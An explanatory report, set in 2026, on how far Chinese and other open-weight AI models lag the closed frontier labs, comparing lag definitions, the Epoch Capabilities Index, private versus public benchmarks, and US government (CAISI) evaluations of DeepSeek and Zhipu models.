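# How far state actors and independent open-source developers lag the frontier AI labs

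## What does it mean to be six months behind?

A frontier AI model is one whose measured capabilities are at or near the highest of any model at the time. In 2026 the main companies building these models, known as frontier labs, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their best models are closed, meaning that the labs sell access but keep the trained parameters (the "weights") to themselves. Officials, lab heads and journalists tend to put other developers of large models about six months behind. The number comes up most in arguments about slowing down. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that US companies can slow only by as much as their lead.

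"Everyone else" includes large Chinese companies, independent developers and state actors. The Chinese companies are the best known. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists tech giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance alongside a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of these firms release their best models as open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Some of the start-ups work at a much larger scale than independent developers. Moonshot AI of Beijing, for example, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Independent developers are non-profits, university groups, small start-ups and volunteer networks that train models without the budget of a technology giant or a state. State actors are government bodies, or organisations under government direction, that train,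 take over or steal models.

One number is unlikely to fit all of these groups. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing hardware, and a university group has far less of it than Alibaba, which has less than OpenAI. A government may have the money but lack the team. It also has options that nobody else has, such as ordering a domestic company to hand over a model, which could immediately bring its lag close to that company's without any research. Independent developers can use whatever the Chinese companies publish on the day it appears, so the models they can use may be years ahead of those they can build.

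Writers often treat a company's AI capabilities as the state's. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028, for example, describes Chinese labs as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party and "not far behind". That may be a fair claim about who could commandeer the models, but it does not measure what any Chinese ministry or army unit has.

### Where the figure comes from

Estimates of about this size were circulating by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model (one that works through many intermediate steps before it answers). David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", said in a Fox News interview (*China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*) that R1 was basically comparable to OpenAI's o1, which he dated to about four months earlier. He estimated a US lead of three to six months by adding a margin on either side of the gap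 between those two models.

Amodei gave a longer figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same month. In the passage that BGR reprinted, he says DeepSeek had come close to US models "7-10 months older". He was counting from training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, DeepSeek had trained its model in November and December, and Sonnet was still ahead on many tests. An article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says R1 replicated o1 only a month after o1 was unveiled, presumably counting from the full o1 in December 2024 rather than the September preview. The same article reports that most experts consulted put China at most six to nine months behind, "if at all". Estimates for one Chinese company therefore ranged from one month to ten, and much of the spread comes from the choice of American model and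 which of its dates to count from.

Later statements mostly stayed inside that range. In May, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that Chinese models were likely three to six months behind. Sacks repeated the three-to-six-month estimate in June, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then clarified that he meant only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A year later, after leaving office, Sacks put the lead at "only six to nine months", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Although his estimate had risen by three months, he still concluded that heavy regulation could make the US lose its lead.

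The versions that spread in the press in the summer of 2026 are harder to trace. Nickel and Miller (2026), in *'It's a hurricane warning'*, a Politico article of 7 June, cited unnamed "recent estimates" that the US had "at most six to 12 months" before Beijing had something comparable to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed officials that spring. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, in July, said US leaders had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. It didn't say whose estimates they were, though it cited an April assessment in which the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called six to eight months the "conventional wisdom" but argued that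 K3 had cut the gap to something like weeks.

"Conventional wisdom" seems about right as a description. Some of it rests on a measurement by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models trail the US frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses that figure as its reference point and notes that most other estimates are close. An article from AEI, Fedasiuk's institute, quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute as saying that China is generally thought to be about seven months behind. Some of this agreement probably comes from people reading the same index, in which case ten commentators who all say "six or seven months" provide much less evidence than ten independent estimates would.

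Estimates still differed after Fedasiuk's revision. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the lag from a "debated 6-9 months" to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was suggesting that tighter export rules and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model) could push Chinese models back to nine months behind.

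All of these figures concern China, mostly Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, and none is an estimate for a non-profit lab or a defence ministry. Lambert gives a single number for "either the open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese" distance, which was reasonable in mid-2026 because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. The six-month lag is sometimes confused with the length of a proposed pause. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

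### Lags in months, gaps in points

Suppose F(t) is the best frontier score on some test on date t, and S(t) is the follower's best score on the same date. "Behind" can then mean any of these:

- The **capability gap** is F(t) − S(t), a difference in points on one date.
- The **backward-looking lag** is the time B for which F(t − B) = S(t): how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now.
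- The **forward-looking lag** is the time W for which S(t + W) = F(t): how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which crossed several of the same benchmark score thresholds, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. As a backward-looking lag, 4.3 months belongs to January 2025 and is the age of the frontier performance that open-weight models had just reached. It is also the forward-looking lag for September 2024, the time open-weight models would take to reach o1-preview's level. But nobody could have known the forward-looking lag in September, just as nobody in January could say how long open-weight models would need to reach the full o1 or whatever OpenAI had by then.

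The 4.3-month figure also applies only to the thresholds that both models crossed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. It also found that open-weight models took more than a year to replicate GPT-4, so the lag has not always been as short as it was for R1.

If the frontier and the follower improve at the same steady rate, the two lags are equal, and the gap in capability is the lag times the rate. In practice, new models arrive in jumps, and a follower that improves more slowly takes longer than the leader did to cover the same distance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both lags for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. K3's score fell between those of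 two OpenAI models, which gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking lag is measured from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. If Moonshot's past trend continues, it will reach Mythos's score on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after that announcement; using the trend for all Chinese models instead gives 11 months. K3 can therefore reasonably be described as about five or about nine months behind, depending on which lag is used. The forward-looking figures are uncertain, because K3's score was preliminary, Mythos's was converted from Anthropic's own variant of the index, and the rest is extrapolation.

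The length of the wait also depends on the date it is counted from. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, more than three of those 8.6 months had already passed, so the remaining wait for a Chinese Mythos was a little over five months. Politico's "six to 12 months" is also a remaining wait. Counted from April, when Mythos appeared, it becomes a forward-looking lag of eight to 14 months. Axios gave the same range for how far China "remained" behind, which most readers would take as the backward-looking lag.

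Much of the argument in July was muddled for this reason. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best US offerings for another six months, and that K3 had rapidly shortened that timeline. If "the best US offerings" means the models then on general sale, Fortune's account is a fair reading of several leaderboards. If it means Mythos, the six-month forecast still looked about right on scaling01's numbers.

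Converting a gap in points into months requires a rate of progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), computes a backward-looking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. The lag is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model and that open-weight model's release. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but it was nine points behind the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. For this reason, yaroslavvb warns against reading the 3.4-month lag as the distance to the frontier. Epoch AI also reports both measures, with open-weight models since January 2026 behind by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. When the frontier advances faster, the same lag in months represents a larger gap in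 capability. Mowshowitz made this point about K3 when he wrote that the months were fewer than before, "but the months are denser now".

### Behind at what?

A follower can also be behind at different things: running a model as good as the frontier labs' models, modifying one, matching the frontier labs' scores with its own model, or training an equally good model from scratch with no one to learn from.

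Running a model takes both the weights and the hardware. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so for eleven days outsiders depended on Moonshot for access to a model with near-frontier scores on some leaderboards. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) points out that even with the weights, running the most capable version requires a cluster of Nvidia chips that costs several million dollars. A large bank or a government can afford that, but most volunteer groups can't. Being able to afford the hardware doesn't give a government access to a closed model. Nickel and Miller write that China reportedly asked Anthropic in April to let it try Mythos, and Anthropic refused.

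Modifying a model means training it further, for example to add a skill or remove a refusal. This also requires access to the weights, but generally far less computing power than the original training. Customers of a closed model can change only what its developer lets them change. An independent developer's lag in this ability is therefore roughly the lag of the best open-weight model it can afford to modify, whoever trained it.

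Benchmark scores measure only the third ability, matching scores, and only for models that outsiders can test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios for *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that the Chinese may well have very good models that they keep private. US labs also hold models back for months before release. The choice of tests also matters. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for K3, scaling01 counted 24 for vision and agentic tasks (long jobs in which the model uses tools) and none for cybersecurity or biology. Mowshowitz added that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort throughout, and he expected it to do worse in practice than its scores suggest.

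Whether a Chinese company could train an equal model independently is much harder to observe, because none has had to. American labs show what works, their models' outputs serve as training data, and specialised datasets get cheaper within months. ChinaTalk estimates that China, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US closely. This estimate is calculated from computing power and a few distillation experiments, and it could be well off. The Decoder reports that Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, with the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle. He and Sacks do not really contradict each other, since a country can be months behind in its models and years behind in the industry that produces them. If the leaders stopped, their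 followers would have less and less to copy, and the ability to train an equal model independently would start to matter more than the scores.

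## How far behind are open-weight models on general benchmarks?

Since early 2025, the best open-weight models have been between two and ten months behind the best closed models on broad sets of benchmarks. Estimates vary mostly because analysts use different tests and define catching up differently. Until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, non-Chinese open-weight models were well ahead of Chinese ones. Since then, the lag has been nearly the same for Chinese open-weight models alone as for all open-weight models.

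### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor way to measure a lag over several years. Once most models score close to 100%, it no longer separates them, and few people go back to run the old models on its replacement. The ECI addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. If GPT-4 and Llama are tested on one benchmark, and Llama and Kimi on another, then GPT-4 and Kimi can be placed on the same scale without sharing a benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes this as "stitching", and Epoch AI now applies it to 41 benchmarks.

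The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores climb around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model therefore needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. This makes ARC-AGI good for ranking two models near 145, but nearly useless for ranking two models at 170 and 180, which would both score close to 100%.

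The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a step of 10 points should mean the same amount of progress anywhere on it. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. If that relation still holds, a model 8 points ahead of another can manage tasks roughly three times as long, such as three hours instead of one.

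Some details of the index matter for measuring a lag. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that the ECI takes each model's best score on each benchmark across all settings, such as how much thinking the model may do. The index therefore describes models at their best, regardless of cost. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% before Epoch AI lists it, so a new open-weight model can be missing for a while after its release. Each new result also changes the fit for every model, so old scores shift. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, had 151.6 points in May and 151.0 in September.

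### From scores to months

In 2024, the usual estimate was that open-weight models were about a year behind the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. Epoch AI reported that at the end of that year, OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and by 29 points on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. But R1, released a month later, is within 3 ECI points of o1 in Epoch AI's current scores.

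In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed and open-weight scores on the index since January 2023. Open-weight models reached the same score an average of 3.5 months later than closed models (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), though the headline gave the lag as three months. On average, they trailed by 7 points at a given time (interval 0 to 14). The gap varied a lot over those nearly three years. Open-weight models took a long time to match GPT-4, but for part of 2024 Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

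Epoch AI calculated its May 2026 estimates, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, differently from its October estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the average time since that date. The gap has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI describes four months as slightly more than its October figure of three months. But the October figure is an average over capability levels and the May figure is an average over days, so the increase is weak evidence that the lag grew.

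To test whether a closed model is "not significantly better" than an open-weight one, the institute redraws its set of benchmark scores at random many times, allowing repeats, and refits the index to each redrawn set. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the redrawn sets.

Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends on how small score differences are treated. When it came out on 20 April 2026, it was the best open-weight model, with 151.6 points. The first closed model to score higher was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had 153.45 points and came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. But two points is a small difference on this index. If Gemini 3 Pro counts as a tie, the lag is measured from the first clearly better model. If that was GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, the lag is 4.3 months. If GPT-5.2 was also a tie and the first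 clearly better model was GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, the lag is only 2.4 months.

According to Epoch AI, the average lag rises from four months to six if an open-weight model must score higher outright. This is longer than K2.6's five-month lag partly because it is a daily average, which includes the time between releases. No open-weight model overtook K2.6 before the end of May, so by then its lag had grown to 6.3 months.

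K2.6's 90% interval in May ran from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the first closed model ahead of it would be GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months. At the high end, K2.6 would have been ahead of every closed model on sale that day. But much of this uncertainty is common to all the models. GPT-5 had an interval of 146.4 to 157.6 in the same table, even though its score is 150 by definition, so the resamples must have been moving the whole upper part of the scale up and down. A resample that put K2.6 at 159 would usually have raised Gemini 3 Pro too, so it makes sense to compare the two within each resample, as the institute does. In Epoch AI's September table, GPT-5 no longer has an interval, and K2.6's has shrunk to between 149.4 and 152.6. If the closed models' scores are right, that range allows a lag of five to eight and a half months and rules out parity.

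Converting the gap in points into months gives another check on the lag. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 8-point gap equals just under seven months of progress, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals six to nine and a half months. This estimate is comparable to the strict lag of six months, not the lag of four, because Epoch AI calculated the gap in points from the scores as they stood, with no allowance for ties. Six and seven months are close enough for a frontier that moves in jumps. The conversion is rough, since OpenAI has taken very different amounts of time to make gains of similar size. Epoch AI likened the 7-point gap of October to the distance from o3 to GPT-5, which took OpenAI less than four months. The 8-point gap of May was similar to the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took eight and a half.

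Six months therefore seems the better estimate for early 2026. Four months is closer to a lower bound, the shortest lag that is plausible given the noise in the scores. The tie rule also shortens the estimated lag when scores are noisier, because noisier scores produce more ties.

Later releases have lagged by both more and less than six months. On the September scores, without ties, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind when it came out in June, and it scored 10.5 points below Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in the table. Kimi K3, released a month later, scored about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. Its lag was at the short end of the 4.4 to 5.3 months estimated from its preliminary score.

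### Public and private benchmarks

Even six months may underestimate the lag. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. A spring 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, tried to measure the difference between public and private results. The study comes from the team that runs WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, and takes nearly all its scores from Epoch AI's database, so it is more a reanalysis of much of the same data than an independent check.

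For most benchmarks, thresholds were set at every 5 percentage points. Each data point is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model first crossing it, plotted at the open-weight model's release date. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, only one counts. A threshold was also excluded if a major untested model would probably have crossed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and it was overruled only to include more data. About 110 data points remained.

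Open-weight models lagged the frontier by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. The two sets of benchmarks have no tests in common, so seeing the same pattern in both offers some reassurance. Counting only Chinese open-weight models hardly changes the results, at least as far back as the release of Llama 3.1.

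These lags are longer than backward-looking lags would be for the same models. One reader asked why Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026, appeared ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, when closed models with similar scores had come out less than ten months before it. The answer was that a new model often passes several thresholds at once, closing some recent gaps and some old ones, and the method measures the age of each gap, not the model's distance from the frontier. This should lengthen the lag most on benchmarks where testers have run few open-weight models, because the jumps in score between tested models are larger.

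A likely reason the lag is almost twice as long on private tests is that open-weight developers train for the public ones. They can do this without giving a model the answers, by building practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark or by adjusting the model until its score goes up. Benchmark questions also leak into training data when nobody filters them out. If so, the lag on private tests is the better guide to the gap in general ability. The paper speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, since frontier labs have more business customers to learn from.

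Some of the difference could have other causes. To keep their questions secret, several testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. These hosts sometimes serve a model with subtle faults that lower its score, which would affect private benchmarks most. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testers send the ARC-AGI questions through the AI companies' own services. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each have two versions, which together make up four of the eight private benchmarks. If this exposure helped the closed models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they should have, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long.

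One weakness of the public benchmarks is that many of the scores come from the developers. About 70% of the scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are the companies' own figures, as are most of those for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper's audit found that a single independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three of them public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a set of mock competition problems) and three private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). The three reasoning tests showed the longest lag of any category, but all are private, so we can't tell from these data whether open-weight models are weak at reasoning or at unfamiliar tests.

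The lag can look short on public scores, which are mostly self-reported. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, shows the Chinese company MiniMax matching Claude Opus 4.6 within a month on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. But no MiniMax model in Epoch AI's September table is within seven points of Opus 4.6. RedMonk acknowledges the limits of benchmarks, calling them the "least worst method" available.

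New tests are useful here because developers have had little chance to train models for them. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a new test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in hacking skills. Seven months is longer than the lag on public tests in the 17-benchmark study and a little shorter than the lag on private ones. Training for the test probably explains a good part of the difference between the public and private figures, though likely not all of it.

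### Catch-up times on other composites

The research firm SemiAnalysis reached a more optimistic conclusion about open-weight models by instead timing how long they took to match an early closed model from each of three eras in the history of language models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used different benchmarks for each era and ran most of them themselves. They scaled the best result in the era to 100 and averaged the scores with equal weights.

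In the early era, Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1-405B, more than a year later. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points of it, and the May 2025 update to R1 closed the remaining gap, 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the current era of agents, K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

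The halving depends heavily on which release the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the firm's own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The team started the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, given its reliability in use. But Opus 4.5 never led the ECI, because Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored three points higher. With only three eras, one such choice can create or remove the pattern. R1's lag similarly depends on the standard for matching o1-preview. R1 did so on some individual benchmarks after 4.3 months, and requiring it to match the whole composite roughly doubles that time.

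Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite. K3 is behind Fable 5 on the ECI and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it scored 57 to Fable 5's 60, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

The Artificial Analysis index has produced some of the shortest lags. In the calculation by yaroslavvb, which covers the 23 open-weight models (out of 324) that beat every open-weight model before them, the lag peaked in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September scores gives nearly the opposite picture for the same models:

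| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Lag on the ECI (from Epoch AI's scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Noise in the ECI cannot account for this. Even at the top of its 90% interval, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be more than five months behind. The discrepancy is probably partly because yaroslavvb applied the 2026 version of the index to every model, whatever its age. Older models score close to the bottom on that version's hard modern tests, where small score differences can change the estimated lag by many months. This would affect the DeepSeek V3 row most, but it does not explain why two recent models look so much closer to the frontier on one index than on the other.

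### The gap that was due to close in December

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin was half joking about the forecast.

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best model's lag of about three months is close to the 3.4 months that yaroslavvb found for GLM-5.2 in June. If the two counts are comparable, the lag barely changed over the half-year in which the trend line had projected it would vanish.

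When Dborin repeated his calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period, which weakens his own forecast. Much of the apparent catching up had come from coding, where open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. This probably explains some of the disagreement in the table above, since an index that leans towards coding will show the lag shrinking, while a broader one can show it holding steady or growing. It also fits the 17-benchmark study, in which the lag has grown since R1. A user who mainly wants a model to write software could reasonably plan on a lag of two or three months, but for unfamiliar problems the evidence suggests about seven or eight.

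## How far behind are China's leading models?

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), have run their own tests on the leading Chinese models. In the spring and summer of 2026 they mostly found lags of four to eight months, depending on the model and the kind of task. The models came from DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Moonshot. All three companies publish their models' weights, so these lags overlap heavily with those for open-weight models in general. The institutes mainly add some tests that the developers had never seen and much more detail about hacking.

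### How CAISI rates a model

CAISI (2026) uses a simpler form of the item response theory behind the ECI, with single tasks in place of benchmark averages. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Unlike Epoch AI's formula, this one has no slope, which means treating every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. That is surely not exactly true, but it makes two models easy to compare. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so dividing one model's odds by another's cancels the difficulty, δ, and gives the same ratio for every task.

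CAISI reports capabilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 at 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a certain task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4's are about 1 to 14, so V4 solves the task about 7% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts V4's success rate between roughly 5% and 8%.

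The gap in benchmark averages is smaller. On PortBench, a test of rewriting command-line tools in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about four and a half times V4's. The factor of 14 applies to individual tasks. Averages show a smaller gap partly because they include easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither solves.

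CAISI converts ratings to months by finding the American model with a similar rating and counting back to its release. The fit behind the V4 result covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain counts equally, as does each benchmark within a domain.

### Eight months or two?

By this method, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the scores DeepSeek published, V4 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older than V4.

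Most of that disagreement comes from three tests that were missing from DeepSeek's report:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, unpublished set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking challenges) | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |

On the other six tests, V4 was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. DeepSeek could arrive at its figure of two months without inflating anything, just by reporting the tests on which V4 did well.

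The eight-month estimate therefore depends on how much weight the three tests deserve. If CAISI weighted each domain equally across the nine tests it ran on V4, the three make up half the total, because hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each and PortBench is half of software engineering. That seems defensible only because models have so little room left to improve on the other tests. For example, every model in the comparison scores at least 90% on the school mathematics.

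Chinese models had shown the same unevenness before. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 93.1% on one of the mathematics sets, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%, and came within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI measured 40.0% for Kimi and 73.5% for GPT-5. Two months earlier, the largest gaps between DeepSeek V3.1 and the best American model had also been in software engineering and hacking.

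The ratings also roughly show how fast the frontier was moving. Opus 4.6, from February, was 199 points ahead of V4, and GPT-5.5, from April, was 460 ahead. If V4 was level with GPT-5, the American frontier took about six months to gain the first 199 points and less than three to gain the next 261.

### Can a US government grader be trusted?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and points to the Artificial Analysis index as an independent measure, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI's announcement of its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, gives this suspicion some basis. It quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that "American AI dominates". But it's hard to say whether political pressure would lengthen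 or shorten CAISI's estimate of the lag, because an official who wants to boast would like a long lag, while one who wants tighter export controls may prefer an alarmingly short one.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the tasks in PortBench are fair, because CAISI built the benchmark itself and keeps the tasks private to prevent developers from training for the test. CAISI has promised a fuller description later.

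CAISI took several steps to answer such doubts. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. It ran V4 on servers it rented itself, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, to avoid the faulty outside hosts that may have lowered Chinese models' scores in other private tests. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to confirm that the model was working properly. One of the two unpublished tests, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, so the government did not write it.

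The GPQA check could miss some server faults, because GPQA questions are multiple choice and a model answers each in one go. If the server mishandled tool calls in the middle of a long job, the GPQA score could be fine while scores on PortBench and the hacking challenges, where V4 did badly, suffered. CAISI also capped the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per task. V4 is cheap per token, so a cap in dollars would have let it work for longer.

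The eight-month estimate is probably still about right, mainly because V4 lagged by 8.5 months on the ECI, an index from outside government. CAISI has also published findings unfavourable to American companies. Although it found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use than comparable American ones, it found V4 cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests.

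The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. The Decoder drew that conclusion from CAISI's chart, on which the American and Chinese trend lines move apart. In its later work, CAISI fits these lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because frontier models began to reason then. But o1 came out shortly before DeepSeek's R1, when the lag was shortest, and lines that start when the gap is unusually small will tend to diverge. CAISI is more cautious in its own text on V4, where it describes an American lead of "roughly 8 months" without saying that the lead is growing.

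### Did GLM-5.2 gain two months?

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. Zhipu rated the model's coding higher, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

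The estimated lag fell from eight months to six in less than two months, but CAISI changed the tests in between, so the fall may not reflect quick progress. The fit for GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks, and the assessment describes exactly 15, none of which is ARC-AGI-2. So abstract reasoning, where V4 was 33 points behind GPT-5.5, no longer counted. CAISI also added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known software flaws.

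The scores are also a reason for caution. CAISI lists results for both Chinese models on eight tests. GLM-5.2 was about seven points ahead on the hacking challenges, where V4's score is an estimate, and two points behind on PortBench. The two models were within about two points of each other on the other six. Yet GLM-5.2 was matched with an American model four months newer than the one matched with V4.

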